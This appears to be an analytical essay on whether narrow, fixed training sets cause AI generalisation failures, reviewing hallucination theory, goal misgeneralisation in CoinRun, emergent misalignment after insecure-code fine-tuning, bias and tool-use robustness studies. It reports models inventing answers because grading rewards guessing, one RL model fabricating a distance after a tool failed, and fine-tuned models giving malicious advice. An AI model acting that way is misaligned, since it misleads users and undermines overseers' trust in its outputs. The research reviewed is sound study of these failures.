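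Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining leads models to write falsehoods even when the training text contains none. Their proof considers a set of statements, half of them true and half random falsehoods, and classifies each as true or false by how much probability the model gives it. The model writes false statements at a rate at least roughly twice the error rate of this classification.

Birthdays are hopeless to sort, because 364 wrong dates look just as plausible as the right one. For arbitrary facts like these, the paper derives a lower limit on errors from the facts that appear only once in the training data:

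error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose fact appears nowhere else in the data, and w is the number of possible wrong answers to each question. The last term, δ, measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of the training text, and standard pretraining keeps it small. The bound holds with probability of at least 99%.

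Suppose the data contain 100 million birthday examples and 20% of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. The second term is 2/364, or about 0.005, and the third is about 0.015, so the model's error rate will be at least about 18%, minus δ. With only 10,000 examples, the third term is about 0.9, which makes the bound negative and therefore uninformative.

The share of facts that appear only once in a model's training data indicates how many facts it has never seen, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the entries in a birdwatcher's log are the only sighting of their species, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about a fifth. Similarly, the share of birthdays that a model has read only once is an estimate of how often it will be asked about someone it has never read about.

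Hallucination is still avoidable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program never hallucinates if it answers a fixed list of questions from a database and replies "I don't know" to anything else. Such a program would imitate ordinary text poorly, so its δ would be large.

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance more often, but Kalai and colleagues argue that grading discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". On 100 questions where a model's best guess has a 20% chance of being right, always guessing scores about 20 points and produces about 80 false statements, while always abstaining scores nothing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way.

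They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold t, and charging t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. With a threshold of 50%, a mistake costs 1 point, so the model that is 20% sure expects 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points from guessing and does better to abstain. With a threshold of 90%, a mistake costs 9 points and the same guess is worth −7. (The paper gives the cost at 75% as 2 points, but its own formula gives 3.)

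The theorem applies to an idealised setting. The argument about grading shows that models have an incentive to guess, but not how much of current models' guessing this incentive explains. Three of the four authors work at OpenAI, and companies choose which tests to train towards, so public leaderboards aren't solely responsible.

Neither explanation fits the criterion for a failure of generalisation. The model lacks the birthday, and it guesses because the grading wrongly rewards guesses. Adding many new kinds of task would not supply the date, and if those tasks were graded the same way, they would also encourage guessing.

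Some factual errors are failures of generalisation. Kalai and colleagues list unfamiliar questions as a further cause of error, such as whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. They are more doubtful that letter-counting errors have this cause. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3, but DeepSeek's R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts letters reliably. They mainly attribute V3's error to the weaker model, since language models receive text in chunks of several letters.

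Recognising when it does not know an answer may also be a skill that a model can generalise. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that a model's internal activity carries information about whether its answer is correct. A model that abstains appropriately when asked about birthdays but guesses confidently when asked for dissertation titles would therefore meet the criterion for a failure of generalisation. Varied training might help if the scoring gives credit for abstaining.

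### Unsafe answers

Safety training fits claim 2 much better. It covers a limited range of requests, and a model may refuse a harmful request in an ordinary form but comply with it in an unusual one. The harm is the same in both cases, and a better learner would have used that pattern to refuse both. Samvelyan developed Rainbow Teaming, an automated search for inputs that make a model misbehave, with this kind of error in mind.

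Other unsafe answers have different causes. A question about which medicines are dangerous together may come from a nurse or from someone who means harm, and the model often cannot tell which. If a flawed scorer rewards bad replies during training, the model will misbehave on the training inputs themselves.

### An agent that runs past the coin

In the cases above, the system lacks something it would need on new inputs, but a system can also do harm with abilities that do carry over. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this in CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the agent starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

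For the test, the researchers put the coin in random places. The agents still got past obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one.

The reward was correct throughout, but the agents scored badly on it even though they had been trained on it. An agent with a badly chosen reward would instead score well on that reward while doing something its designers dislike. To find out what the agents had learned, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. In all 114 runs in which the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going, so its goal was apparently to move right rather than to reach the wall.

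The success rate alone can hide this problem. The later study *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because an agent heading right often runs into the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) suggests that the remaining difference may come from the standard agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

The CoinRun failure meets the criterion, but it also involves missing information, because nothing in the training levels distinguished "get the coin" from "go right". Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows this more clearly. They trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then had it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases, but nothing in its training had indicated that shape mattered more than colour.

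Unlike the missing birthdays, this information is easy to supply, because one rule covers every level. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level later found them anywhere in the level.

These results give only limited support to open-ended training. The agent in the 2023 study trained on 100,000 different levels, but this variety did not teach it the intended goal as long as the coin stayed in the same place. A task generator has to vary the feature that distinguishes the intended goal from the one the agent might learn instead, and its designers may not know which feature that is.

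### Bad behaviour that spreads

Fine-tuning a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect.

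The original rate depends on the questions asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the model misbehaved in 20% of its answers to eight questions, which the discoverers had chosen for their interesting results after seeing the answers. On 48 questions registered in advance, it misbehaved in 6% of its answers. The lower figure is the better estimate of how far the behaviour had spread.

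Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, extended the experiment to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Training on bad advice in any of these fields produced broad misalignment, while training on good advice did not. A model that had learned to give wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when a user wanted money quickly. RL with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers had a similar effect on the reasoning model o3-mini.

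Wang and colleagues found patterns of activity inside GPT-4o that correspond to disreputable characters. Strengthening one of them, which they call the "toxic persona", made the ordinary model misbehave, and weakening it reduced misbehaviour in the misaligned versions. On this account, fine-tuning teaches the model to play a character who would write insecure code, and the model then plays that character in other contexts too.

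Later studies reproduce the effect at widely varying rates. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports rates of 16.67% to 35% across four models and three datasets. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports 26.8% for a model fine-tuned on medical advice, 34.5% for one fine-tuned on finance and 27.3% for one fine-tuned on sports, all on questions outside the training topic. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment scores fell in four large models, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5-397B, after training on insecure code.

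Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect less often. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, twice each, and only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned both times. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice misaligned all 12, but the test contained many questions about harm and safety, so some of the measured misalignment may be the training topic reappearing.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, removed test questions that overlapped with the training topic. They used 13 datasets on eight open models and scored the change in behaviour from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible behaviour). Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, whose unusual architecture may have limited how much of the model the fine-tuning could change. Ministral also lost nearly 7 percentage points on ability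 tests, so part of its high score may reflect incompetence.

Domingues and colleagues saw no clear link between model size and susceptibility, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein report that larger models are more susceptible. The two results are compatible because Schreiber and Goldstein's result depends on models above 200 billion parameters, and Domingues and colleagues included none above 70 billion. The smaller models gave almost no misaligned answers to the original eight questions after training on insecure code, as Schreiber and Goldstein would predict.

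It is less clear how easily developers can undo or avoid the effect. Wang and colleagues used 200 good examples to remove it from a model trained on insecure code. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues at first saw an even faster recovery in a 14-billion-parameter model, but their good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping the fine-tuning early, which in five of seven affected runs prevented the misalignment and preserved at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tried other learning schedules and found no run that was clearly better aligned and had learned the task equally well.

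Read strictly, the criterion makes emergent misalignment a failure of generalisation, since the model does what its trainers taught it on code but misbehaves elsewhere. Yet the model would be safer if it generalised less. More varied training would help only if the additional examples were good. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers and found that the outcome depended on the share of incorrect ones. A generator that produced endless new tasks could make the problem worse if the scorer were flawed.

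### Two kinds of bias

A system can be biased by being less accurate for some groups. The classic example is Gender Shades, a 2018 audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru of commercial programs that guess gender from a photograph. The programs made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The usual explanation is that developers had relied on photo collections with few darker-skinned women. A bias with this cause fits the criterion for a failure of generalisation, and adding photographs of the neglected groups is an obvious remedy.

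Stereotyped outputs need not be failures of generalisation, because a model can learn stereotypes accurately from its data. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes simple programs that represent a word's meaning by the words that tend to appear near it. After training on ordinary text, these programs show associations like those that psychologists measure in people, because the text itself contains the bias.

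Developers have trained recent models not to display such associations, with partial success. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) finds that models mostly suppress stereotypes when a question identifies a person's group by a label or a name. All eight open-weight models stereotyped more when the question only implied the group through some characteristic and the text did not settle the answer. Larger size did not prevent this. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 had the highest bias score, 0.39, compared with 0.23 for the much smaller Mistral-7B.

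Older models showed a similar pattern. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises work by Bai and colleagues in which models such as GPT-4 passed standard tests of explicit bias but showed implicit bias in every category, most severely for race. Larger models tended to do worse. This seems to conflict with the idea that stereotypes are a failure to generalise, because we would expect more capable models to generalise better.

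The stereotype itself therefore doesn't meet the criterion, but the attempt to suppress it does, because the models behave well with the obvious cues that post-training seems to have covered and badly with subtler ones. More varied training examples might extend the suppression to subtler cues, but the underlying association would probably remain.

### Causes and remedies

Samvelyan could argue that the cause of an error doesn't matter, because training can reduce a model's regret on a prompt whatever caused it. But this requires a judge who knows the best answer, and correcting one answer has to help the model with other prompts. Unsafe answers to oddly worded requests meet both conditions fairly well. Errors about obscure birthdays meet them less well, because someone has to look up each date and the correction teaches the model only that date.

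Claim 2 is therefore true of only some errors in each of his three categories. In the table, "more varied tasks" means a wider range of training inputs with the scoring unchanged.

| Error | Cause | Failure of generalisation? | Would more varied tasks help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong date for an obscure birthday | Missing information | No | No, but looking it up would |
| Guessing instead of "I don't know" | Reward for the wrong thing | No | No, the grading has to change |
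| Repeating a popular myth | Wrong training data | No | Not unless they correct the myth |
| Wrong answer to an unfamiliar kind of question | Training covered too few kinds of question | Yes | Yes |
| Unsafe reply to an unusually worded request | Safety training too narrow | Yes | Yes, if they include unusual wording |
| Running past the coin | Training did not separate the coin from the right-hand end | Yes, of the goal | Yes, if the coin moves |
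| General misbehaviour after narrow fine-tuning | A bad lesson that spreads too widely | Yes, but from generalising too much | Only if the added examples are good |
| Lower accuracy for some groups | Too few examples of those groups | Yes | Yes, if they include those groups |
| Stereotyped associations | Biased training data, faithfully learned | No | Probably not |
| Suppressing stereotypes only when the cue is obvious | Post-training too narrow | Yes | Probably |

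## Whether a fixed set of training tasks is the cause

More varied tasks would help with some of the errors in the table above if narrow training caused them. Samvelyan's third claim is that agents generalise poorly because they train on a fixed, finite set of challenges. Researchers have tested this both by enlarging the set with everything else unchanged and by changing the training method on the same set. If changing the method also improves generalisation, the set can't be the only cause.

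### How a fixed set can make an agent brittle

An agent that practises the same 200 mazes often enough can memorise a list of moves for each one and never learn how to search. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this with Procgen, a suite of 16 games they introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on levels that always came in the same order, with each run ending at the first failure, much as Atari agents train. The agents became competent at the first several levels of most games, but shuffling the order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the levels in general.

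An agent can also learn a rule that is general but wrong, because it relies on a cue that happens to work in training. The Pong agents that watched the opponent's paddle did this, as did the CoinRun agents that ran to the right.

The agent may also be unsure which environment it is in. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, call this "implicit partial observability". An environment is partly observed if the agent can't see something that matters, such as what lies around the next corner. Ghosh and colleagues point out that limited training can create the same uncertainty even when everything is in view.

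Their example is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It has a hand-drawn map of their location, but it has trained on only a few such maps and may misread this one. It could instead peek through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo. In the training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map correctly, so RL trains it to rely on the map. If it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it would do better to peek.

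### A maze with a painting and a window

For example, suppose every maze has two doors. One leads to the exit, and the other ends the run with no reward. A painting at the start indicates the right door, but each maze has a different painting, and the agent has to learn how to read them. Going straight to the right door gets the agent out on the 10th move. The agent can also see the exit through a window, but going past the window adds four moves. Leaving the maze earns a reward of 1, discounted by a factor of 0.99 for each move of delay.

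By the end of training, the agent knows every painting in its 200 mazes. Suppose it reads 60% of new paintings correctly.

| Policy | Training mazes | New mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Go by the painting | 0.99⁹ = 0.914 | 0.6 × 0.914 = 0.548 |
| Look through the window first | 0.99¹³ = 0.878 | 0.878 |

Relying on the painting is better in every training maze, so RL trains the agent to do this. On new mazes this policy is much worse, because the agent never gathers the information it now lacks. The policy would be better there only if the agent read more than 96% of new paintings correctly (0.878 / 0.914).

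An agent that knows what the painting means wastes time by looking through the window in every maze, old or new. Looking helps only when the agent may be wrong about the painting. By the end of training that is never the case, so the agent has no reason to learn to look.

Ghosh and colleagues express this in general terms. If D is the agent's training experience, the expected score of a policy π on a new task is

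expected score(π) = Σ P(M | D) × J(π, M)

The sum runs over every environment M that is consistent with the training, P(M | D) is the probability that M is the real one, and J(π, M) is the policy's score in M. The new maze has two possible environments, one where the agent's reading of the painting is right (60%) and one where it is wrong (40%). Standard RL finds the best policy for the training tasks as if the environment were fully known, instead of maximising this average. Ghosh and colleagues prove that such a policy can do arbitrarily worse on new tasks than the best available policy.

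The best policy for new tasks usually needs memory, because earlier events in a run are evidence about which environment the agent is in. Ghosh and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which an agent must name the item of clothing in a picture. It loses a point for each wrong guess and keeps guessing until it is right. An agent trained with DQN, a standard RL method, either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong answer at every step.

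Suppose the picture is a shirt with probability 64% and a coat with probability 36%. An agent with memory guesses "shirt" and then, if necessary, "coat", so it makes 0.36 wrong guesses on average. An agent without memory that always guesses "shirt" never finishes if the picture is a coat. The best strategy without memory is to guess at random, choosing each label in proportion to the square root of its probability. An agent that does this guesses "shirt" 57% of the time and makes 0.96 wrong guesses on average.

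### More training levels

If the painting-reading agent trained on enough mazes, it would be able to read nearly every new painting and so do well on new mazes. Experiments with games show that larger training sets have this effect.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun and trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels. Every agent trained for 256 million steps. The generalisation gap was substantial with fewer than 4,000 levels and still noticeable with 16,000. Agents did best when every run used a new level, about 2 million in all.

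The Procgen study repeated the experiment on 16 games, training agents on 100 to 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. In almost every game, agents trained on small sets did much worse on new levels. Agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap.

These results are the best evidence for claim 3. The amount of practice was the same throughout, so the greater variety of levels must have made the difference. But 10,000 levels are also a fixed, finite set. The smaller sets contained too few levels, and in these games a large fixed set was enough to solve the problem.

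Some evidence also supports the "learning wall", the idea that an agent stops improving once it has learned all it can from a fixed set of tasks. Beyond a certain size, larger training sets raised agents' scores on the training levels as well as on new ones. This is surprising because in other kinds of machine learning a larger set is usually harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a large set acts as a curriculum, in which skills learned on some levels help on others.

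The test levels always came from the same generator as the training levels, so agents were tested only on new levels of the same game. The experiments don't show that training on 10,000 levels of one game would prepare an agent for different rules.

### Different training on the same levels

Ghosh and colleagues improved generalisation without adding training levels. Their method, LEEP, trains four policies, each on its own random sample of the training levels, and penalises each policy for departing from a combination of all four. The combined policy gives weight to any action that at least one of the four favours. When the training levels don't determine the right action, the four policies tend to favour different ones, so the combined policy tries several.

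After training on 200 levels of each of four Procgen games, LEEP scored higher on new levels than PPO, a widely used RL method, in three games and about the same in the fourth. Its generalisation gap was smaller in all four. With only 50 training mazes, PPO's score on new mazes fell during training until it was lower than that of its initial random policy, but LEEP's score did not decline in this way.

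Generalisation also depends on the network and how it is trained. Larger networks did better on new levels in both the CoinRun and Procgen studies, and *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale* (2024) takes the same approach. With 500 fixed CoinRun levels, Cobbe and colleagues also raised scores on new levels by covering random patches of the picture and penalising large weights. Making the agent's moves more random during training helped even more.

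A small training set is therefore one cause of poor generalisation, along with the training method and the network. On Procgen, changing the method narrowed the generalisation gap, while a large enough training set closed it. Designers who can easily generate more levels should probably do that first. A better method is more useful when new tasks are hard to create, as they are for a robot that has to practise in real buildings.

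### A language model with changed tools

Game-playing agents usually start training with no knowledge. A language model has already learned from a vast range of text, so further training on a narrow set of tasks might harm its generalisation less. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model.

The researchers gave the model 12 tools for looking up places in Beijing. A typical task gives a phone number and asks for the coordinates of the place it belongs to. No tool finds this directly, so the model has to look up the name from the number and then the coordinates from the name. They used 6,050 tasks for training and another 880 for testing. They also replaced the places' names with random strings so that the model could not already know the answers.

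Lv and colleagues trained one copy of the model by supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates worked solutions, and another by RL, with reward mainly for correct answers. They describe the results on new tasks of the familiar kind as "near-perfect", but their detailed figures imply 82% for the fine-tuned model and 91% for the RL model, compared with 29% for the original model.

They then changed the queries, the tools, the tools' feedback and finally the whole subject. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the end of training. Where the researchers changed one tool at a time, it gives the average over those tools.

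| Change | Fine-tuned model | RL model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82 | 91 |
| Query reworded | 78 | 75 |
| Query padded with irrelevant text | 75 | 61 |
| Tool name replaced by a random code | 65 | 86 |
| Familiar tool given a new purpose, with a substitute available | 50 | 69 |
| Discount in a pricing tool changed | 73 | 92 |
| Tool returns nothing | 55 | 63 |
| Tool returns an error that names a replacement | 57 | 89 |
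| Order of dependence between tools reversed | 40 | 44 |
| Places replaced by medical facilities | 59 | 88 |

The fine-tuned model depended heavily on the tools' names. It often called a familiar tool even when the description stated that the tool no longer did its old job. It also tended to ignore error messages. Lv and colleagues suggest that it ignored them because the worked solutions it trained on contained only successful calls, so it never had to react to a failure. The RL model received error codes when it made mistakes during training. Both copies trained on the same tasks, but the RL model's training on them was more varied.

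However, padding a query with irrelevant text lowered the RL model's score by 30 percentage points, compared with 7 for the fine-tuned model. Both did very badly when the researchers reversed the order in which the tools depended on each other, for example by making a tool that had turned phone numbers into names do the opposite. The RL model's success with medical facilities is less impressive than it sounds, because those tasks had the same logical structure as the originals under new names.

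Lv and colleagues report that robustness declines as training continues. This is true of the generalisation gap, but it could wrongly suggest that scores on changed tasks fell. When a familiar tool had a new purpose, the RL model's accuracy rose from 48% early in training to 69% at the end. Its accuracy on unchanged tasks rose faster, so the gap grew from 6 points to 23. After training on a fixed set of tasks, both models scored higher than the original model on every change in the table, though they improved more on familiar tasks.

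Fine-tuning made the model worse at recognising impossible tasks. When a necessary tool had failed with no alternative, the original model refused to answer 12.2% of the time and the fine-tuned model 0.2%. The RL model often noticed the failure but still made up an answer. In one case it noted that the distance tool was unavailable, then assumed a distance of 10,000 metres. All its training tasks had been solvable, and its reward had favoured giving an answer.

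### Adding disturbances to the training set

Lv and colleagues then altered 30% of the fine-tuning examples. Some contained unexpected feedback followed by a sensible correction, some contained a fatal error followed by a refusal, and some had different tool names and descriptions.

The fine-tuned model had lost 50% of its accuracy on unchanged tasks when the ticket-price tool was given a new purpose. With the new training, it lost 4%. The loss from moving to medical facilities fell from 28% to 10%. (The paper labels this second result as the test with reversed dependencies, but the original figures match those for medical facilities.) The model now refused 99.6% of the impossible tasks, and its good results elsewhere suggest that it was not refusing everything.

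Each type of disturbance helped mainly with changes that resembled it. A model trained only with the fatal errors refused 99.2% of impossible tasks, but still lost 39% of its accuracy when the ticket-price tool had a new purpose. A model trained only with the new names and descriptions lost 15% of its accuracy when that tool changed, but refused just 2.1% of impossible tasks. Lv and colleagues generated the disturbances without using the specific test variations, but they chose the types after seeing where the model failed, so the tests were less new to the retrained model than to the original one.

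This experiment supports a weaker form of claim 3. The original training set was too narrow, and broadening it removed most of the damage, but the broader set was still fixed. Broadening it worked because the researchers knew what was missing, which a developer may not know before a system goes into use.

The study covers one small model, and the leading models of 2026 may cope much better. The pattern appeared again when the researchers replaced one tool with a live driving-distance service and retrained both models, so it is not limited to artificial tools.

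### What a competent agent must have learned

The experiments don't show how much variety is enough. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) approaches the question by proving that any sufficiently competent agent must have learned a world model, defined as an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state of the environment to another.

Their theorem makes several assumptions about the environment. It has a finite number of states, the agent can see the current state in full, and it can get from any state to any other. There are at least two actions, and the probabilities of their results never change. The agent receives a goal, which may consist of up to n steps to achieve in order, or a choice between such sequences. Its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance for every goal up to that length. Then anyone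 who can query the agent's policy can work out each transition probability P to within

error ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Suppose a maze has an icy square on which the agent moves as intended 80% of the time. If the agent achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate on goals of up to 51 steps, its policy must contain this probability to within about 8 percentage points. If it does equally well on goals of up to 201 steps, the error is at most about 4 points. Even if it achieves only half the best possible success rate on goals of up to 51 steps, the error is at most about 11 points.

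The proof derives the probability from the agent's choices between incompatible goals. For example, it might choose between crossing the ice 50 times with at most 5 slips and crossing it 50 times with more than 5. A competent agent picks the more likely result. Raising the cutoff from 5 until the agent's choice changes shows roughly how often it slips.

An agent that pursues only immediate results is an exception, because it can choose the best action even if its policy contains no information about how likely that action is to work. The requirement appears stricter than necessary. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered an accurate model from agents that did well on average but failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't observe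 their whole environment.

The theorem gives some support to varied training, since an agent can't be good at many long tasks without learning how its environment works. It gives less support to endless training, because the proof uses only n simple goals. A small, well-chosen set of tasks can therefore require all the knowledge an agent needs for any other goal in the same environment, though the agent may still not use that knowledge well.

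Richens and colleagues combine their theorem with earlier work by Richens and Everitt to show that an agent needs more causal knowledge to adapt to changed environments than to pursue new goals. For example, a maze agent that knows how often it slips on ice can plan a route to any square, but it can't work out from this how it would move if the ice melted. Training on many goals in one maze is therefore not enough to prepare an agent for new rules, so the training has to vary the rules as well.

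### Language models that learned from fixed text

Language models are the most obvious counterexample to claim 3. Developers train them on a fixed collection of text, yet the models can do many tasks they weren't specifically trained for, such as explaining a newly written program.

Samvelyan could reply that the collection is fixed but varied, since predicting the next words of recipes, legal arguments and computer programs amounts to a huge range of tasks. This variety could produce unexpected abilities if, as Richens and colleagues suggest, a system that has to do well on many training tasks learns an implicit model of the world, which it can then use for tasks it has never practised. After training on text, current models also train on many other tasks, some in generated environments, so text alone may not explain all their abilities.

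This reply is plausible, but it weakens the claim. If a fixed collection can be varied enough to produce general abilities, the failures aren't caused by the collection being fixed. Samvelyan would then have to argue that fixed collections tend to leave gaps, or that developers will eventually run out of useful text. Those are reasons to generate new tasks, but they don't show that every fixed set leads to brittleness.

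### Better memory without new training

Another objection is that some failures on new tasks disappear without further training. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled when OpenAI changed how its harness handled memory.

The analysis by Ghosh and colleagues helps explain such a result. An agent in an unfamiliar game has to work out which of many possible games it is playing, and it can't do this if it keeps forgetting what it has found out.

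However, memory helps only an agent that has learned to use it. A perfect memory wouldn't help the agent that relies on the painting, because it never looks through the window and so has nothing useful to remember. GPT-5.6 Sol could benefit from its notes because its training had already taught it to explore and to reason about what it found. The objection is a good reason to fix the memory before blaming the training set, but the training set may still matter.

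### Learning that continues after deployment

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of RL, and his former student Khurram Javed have a different diagnosis. They founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises their "big world hypothesis" that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. They argue that any agent's knowledge is therefore a rough approximation that it has to keep updating, and that a system that stops learning when its developers release it will fall behind.

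Sutton would agree with Samvelyan that a fixed training set is inadequate, but he rejects replacing it with generated data. He and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake". If they are right, a task generator has the same basic flaw as a fixed set, because it can produce only what its small model of the world allows. In that case, claim 3 would be roughly true, but claim 4 would fail.

One reply is that a generator can be useful without matching the world. It can teach general habits, such as checking through the window when a painting is unfamiliar, and the agent can then find out the details. GPT-6 Astra learned the rules of new games in this way during a single run, without any change to the model. But what a model learns during a run is lost afterwards unless something saves it, so this is only a partial substitute for the lasting learning Sutton has in mind.

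A continual learning system still has to make a first attempt at each new task, and in medicine or driving a bad first attempt can do serious harm. Learning new things can also make a network lose old skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton says this is "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop. A cure would be important because fine-tuned language models still often have this problem.

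The two remedies are compatible. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent in an environment too complex to model in advance will need to do some of its learning while acting there, and that how fast it can act will limit how fast it learns. Generated tasks could give such an agent a better starting point and spare it some serious mistakes, even if Sutton is right that they can't prepare it for everything.

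## What makes training open-ended, and how the next task is chosen

A task generator can run forever without giving an agent anything new to learn. A program that randomly makes each square of a 10 by 10 grid either wall or floor can produce about 10³⁰ layouts. No agent will run out of them, but one that has learned a good search method gains nothing from the next maze. Samvelyan's fourth claim, that endless new challenges produce agents that can handle unseen tasks, therefore depends on which tasks the generator can produce and how training chooses among them.

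### A definition that depends on the observer

In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) call a system open-ended if an observer finds its products both novel and learnable. The products can be any sequence, such as mazes, scientific papers or successive versions of a game-playing program. The observer studies the first t products and tries to predict a later one, product T, with expected error ℓ(t, T).

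The products are novel if a less predictable one always lies further ahead:

for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T)

They are learnable if studying more of them always makes any given later product easier to predict:

for every t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T)

The table gives invented errors for an observer of mazes.

| Mazes studied | Error on the 300th | Error on the 400th | Error on the 500th |
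|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 200 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

The errors rise from left to right because later mazes are harder to predict (novelty), and fall from top to bottom because further study makes them easier to predict (learnability).

Hughes and colleagues mostly have a human observer in mind, but in open-ended training the observer that matters is the agent. The formal definition fits this case only loosely, because the agent has to solve the mazes rather than predict them.

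Even a system that meets the definition can leave gaps. Hughes and colleagues give the Go program AlphaGo as an example of open-endedness, because it kept finding strategies that expert players found surprising and could learn from. But researchers later beat reimplementations of its successor, AlphaZero, with strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that novelty and learnability don't guarantee that a system explores every part of a problem. This is a problem for claim 4, which needs the training to cover whatever the agent will meet later.

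### Noise, building blocks and evolution

A television showing random static is learnable at first, because the observer can work out how often each shade appears. After that, every picture is equally hard to predict, so the static stops being novel. If someone keeps switching the television to a new, arbitrary kind of static, each change may surprise the observer, but the earlier kinds don't help predict the next one, so the static stays novel without being learnable. Neither case is open-ended, because open-endedness requires both novelty and learnability.

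A task generator with a fixed set of building blocks is often open-ended only for a while. Hughes and colleagues cite AdA, an agent trained in XLand2, a simulated 3D world with 25 billion task variants. AdA's new abilities kept surprising observers for about a month of training, and then the novelty began to level off. A small set of blocks doesn't by itself limit novelty, since 26 letters have been enough for all of English literature. Novelty runs out when the blocks can only form tasks up to a certain size, or when larger combinations require no new skill. For example, a maze of a million squares built from familiar corridors is mostly a longer version of a familiar task.

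Biological evolution is the model for much of this work, and Hughes and colleagues intend their definition to include it. Evolution keeps producing forms of life that no one would have expected from earlier ones, yet each lineage is partly predictable because offspring differ only slightly from their parents. A program called POET imitates this process by pairing each of many agents with a terrain, altering the terrains slightly and sometimes moving an agent to another terrain. Some agents eventually crossed terrains that direct training could not prepare them for. POET's progress would still level off once its agents could cross every terrain its settings can describe.

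### How open-ended training differs from related methods

| Method | What determines the next task | Is it open-ended? |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural generation | A program that builds tasks from a seed | Only if its tasks keep teaching the agent something |
| Domain randomisation | A random draw | Not by design, because the draw ignores what the agent can do |
| Hand-made curriculum | A person's list, usually from easy to hard | No, because the list ends |
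| Self-play | The agent's own current skill, which sets the opponent's strength | It can be, but only within one game |
| Continual learning | Whatever the agent encounters next | Not necessarily, because the agent may keep returning to the same few strategies |

These categories overlap. An open-ended method may generate its tasks procedurally and then add a rule for choosing the ones that suit the agent.

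Prominent supporters of open-ended training include Kenneth Stanley, Jeff Clune and Tim Rocktäschel. Stanley and Joel Lehman argued in 2015 that searching for novelty can work better than aiming directly at a goal, because the steps towards a solution often don't resemble the solution. Clune has proposed algorithms that would generate their own training tasks as part of learning how to build a general AI. Rocktäschel co-wrote the paper by Hughes and colleagues and helped develop several of the methods for choosing tasks. Recursive, a company that launched in May 2026, also backs the approach. This support is a reason to take the idea seriously, but only test results on unseen tasks can show whether it works.

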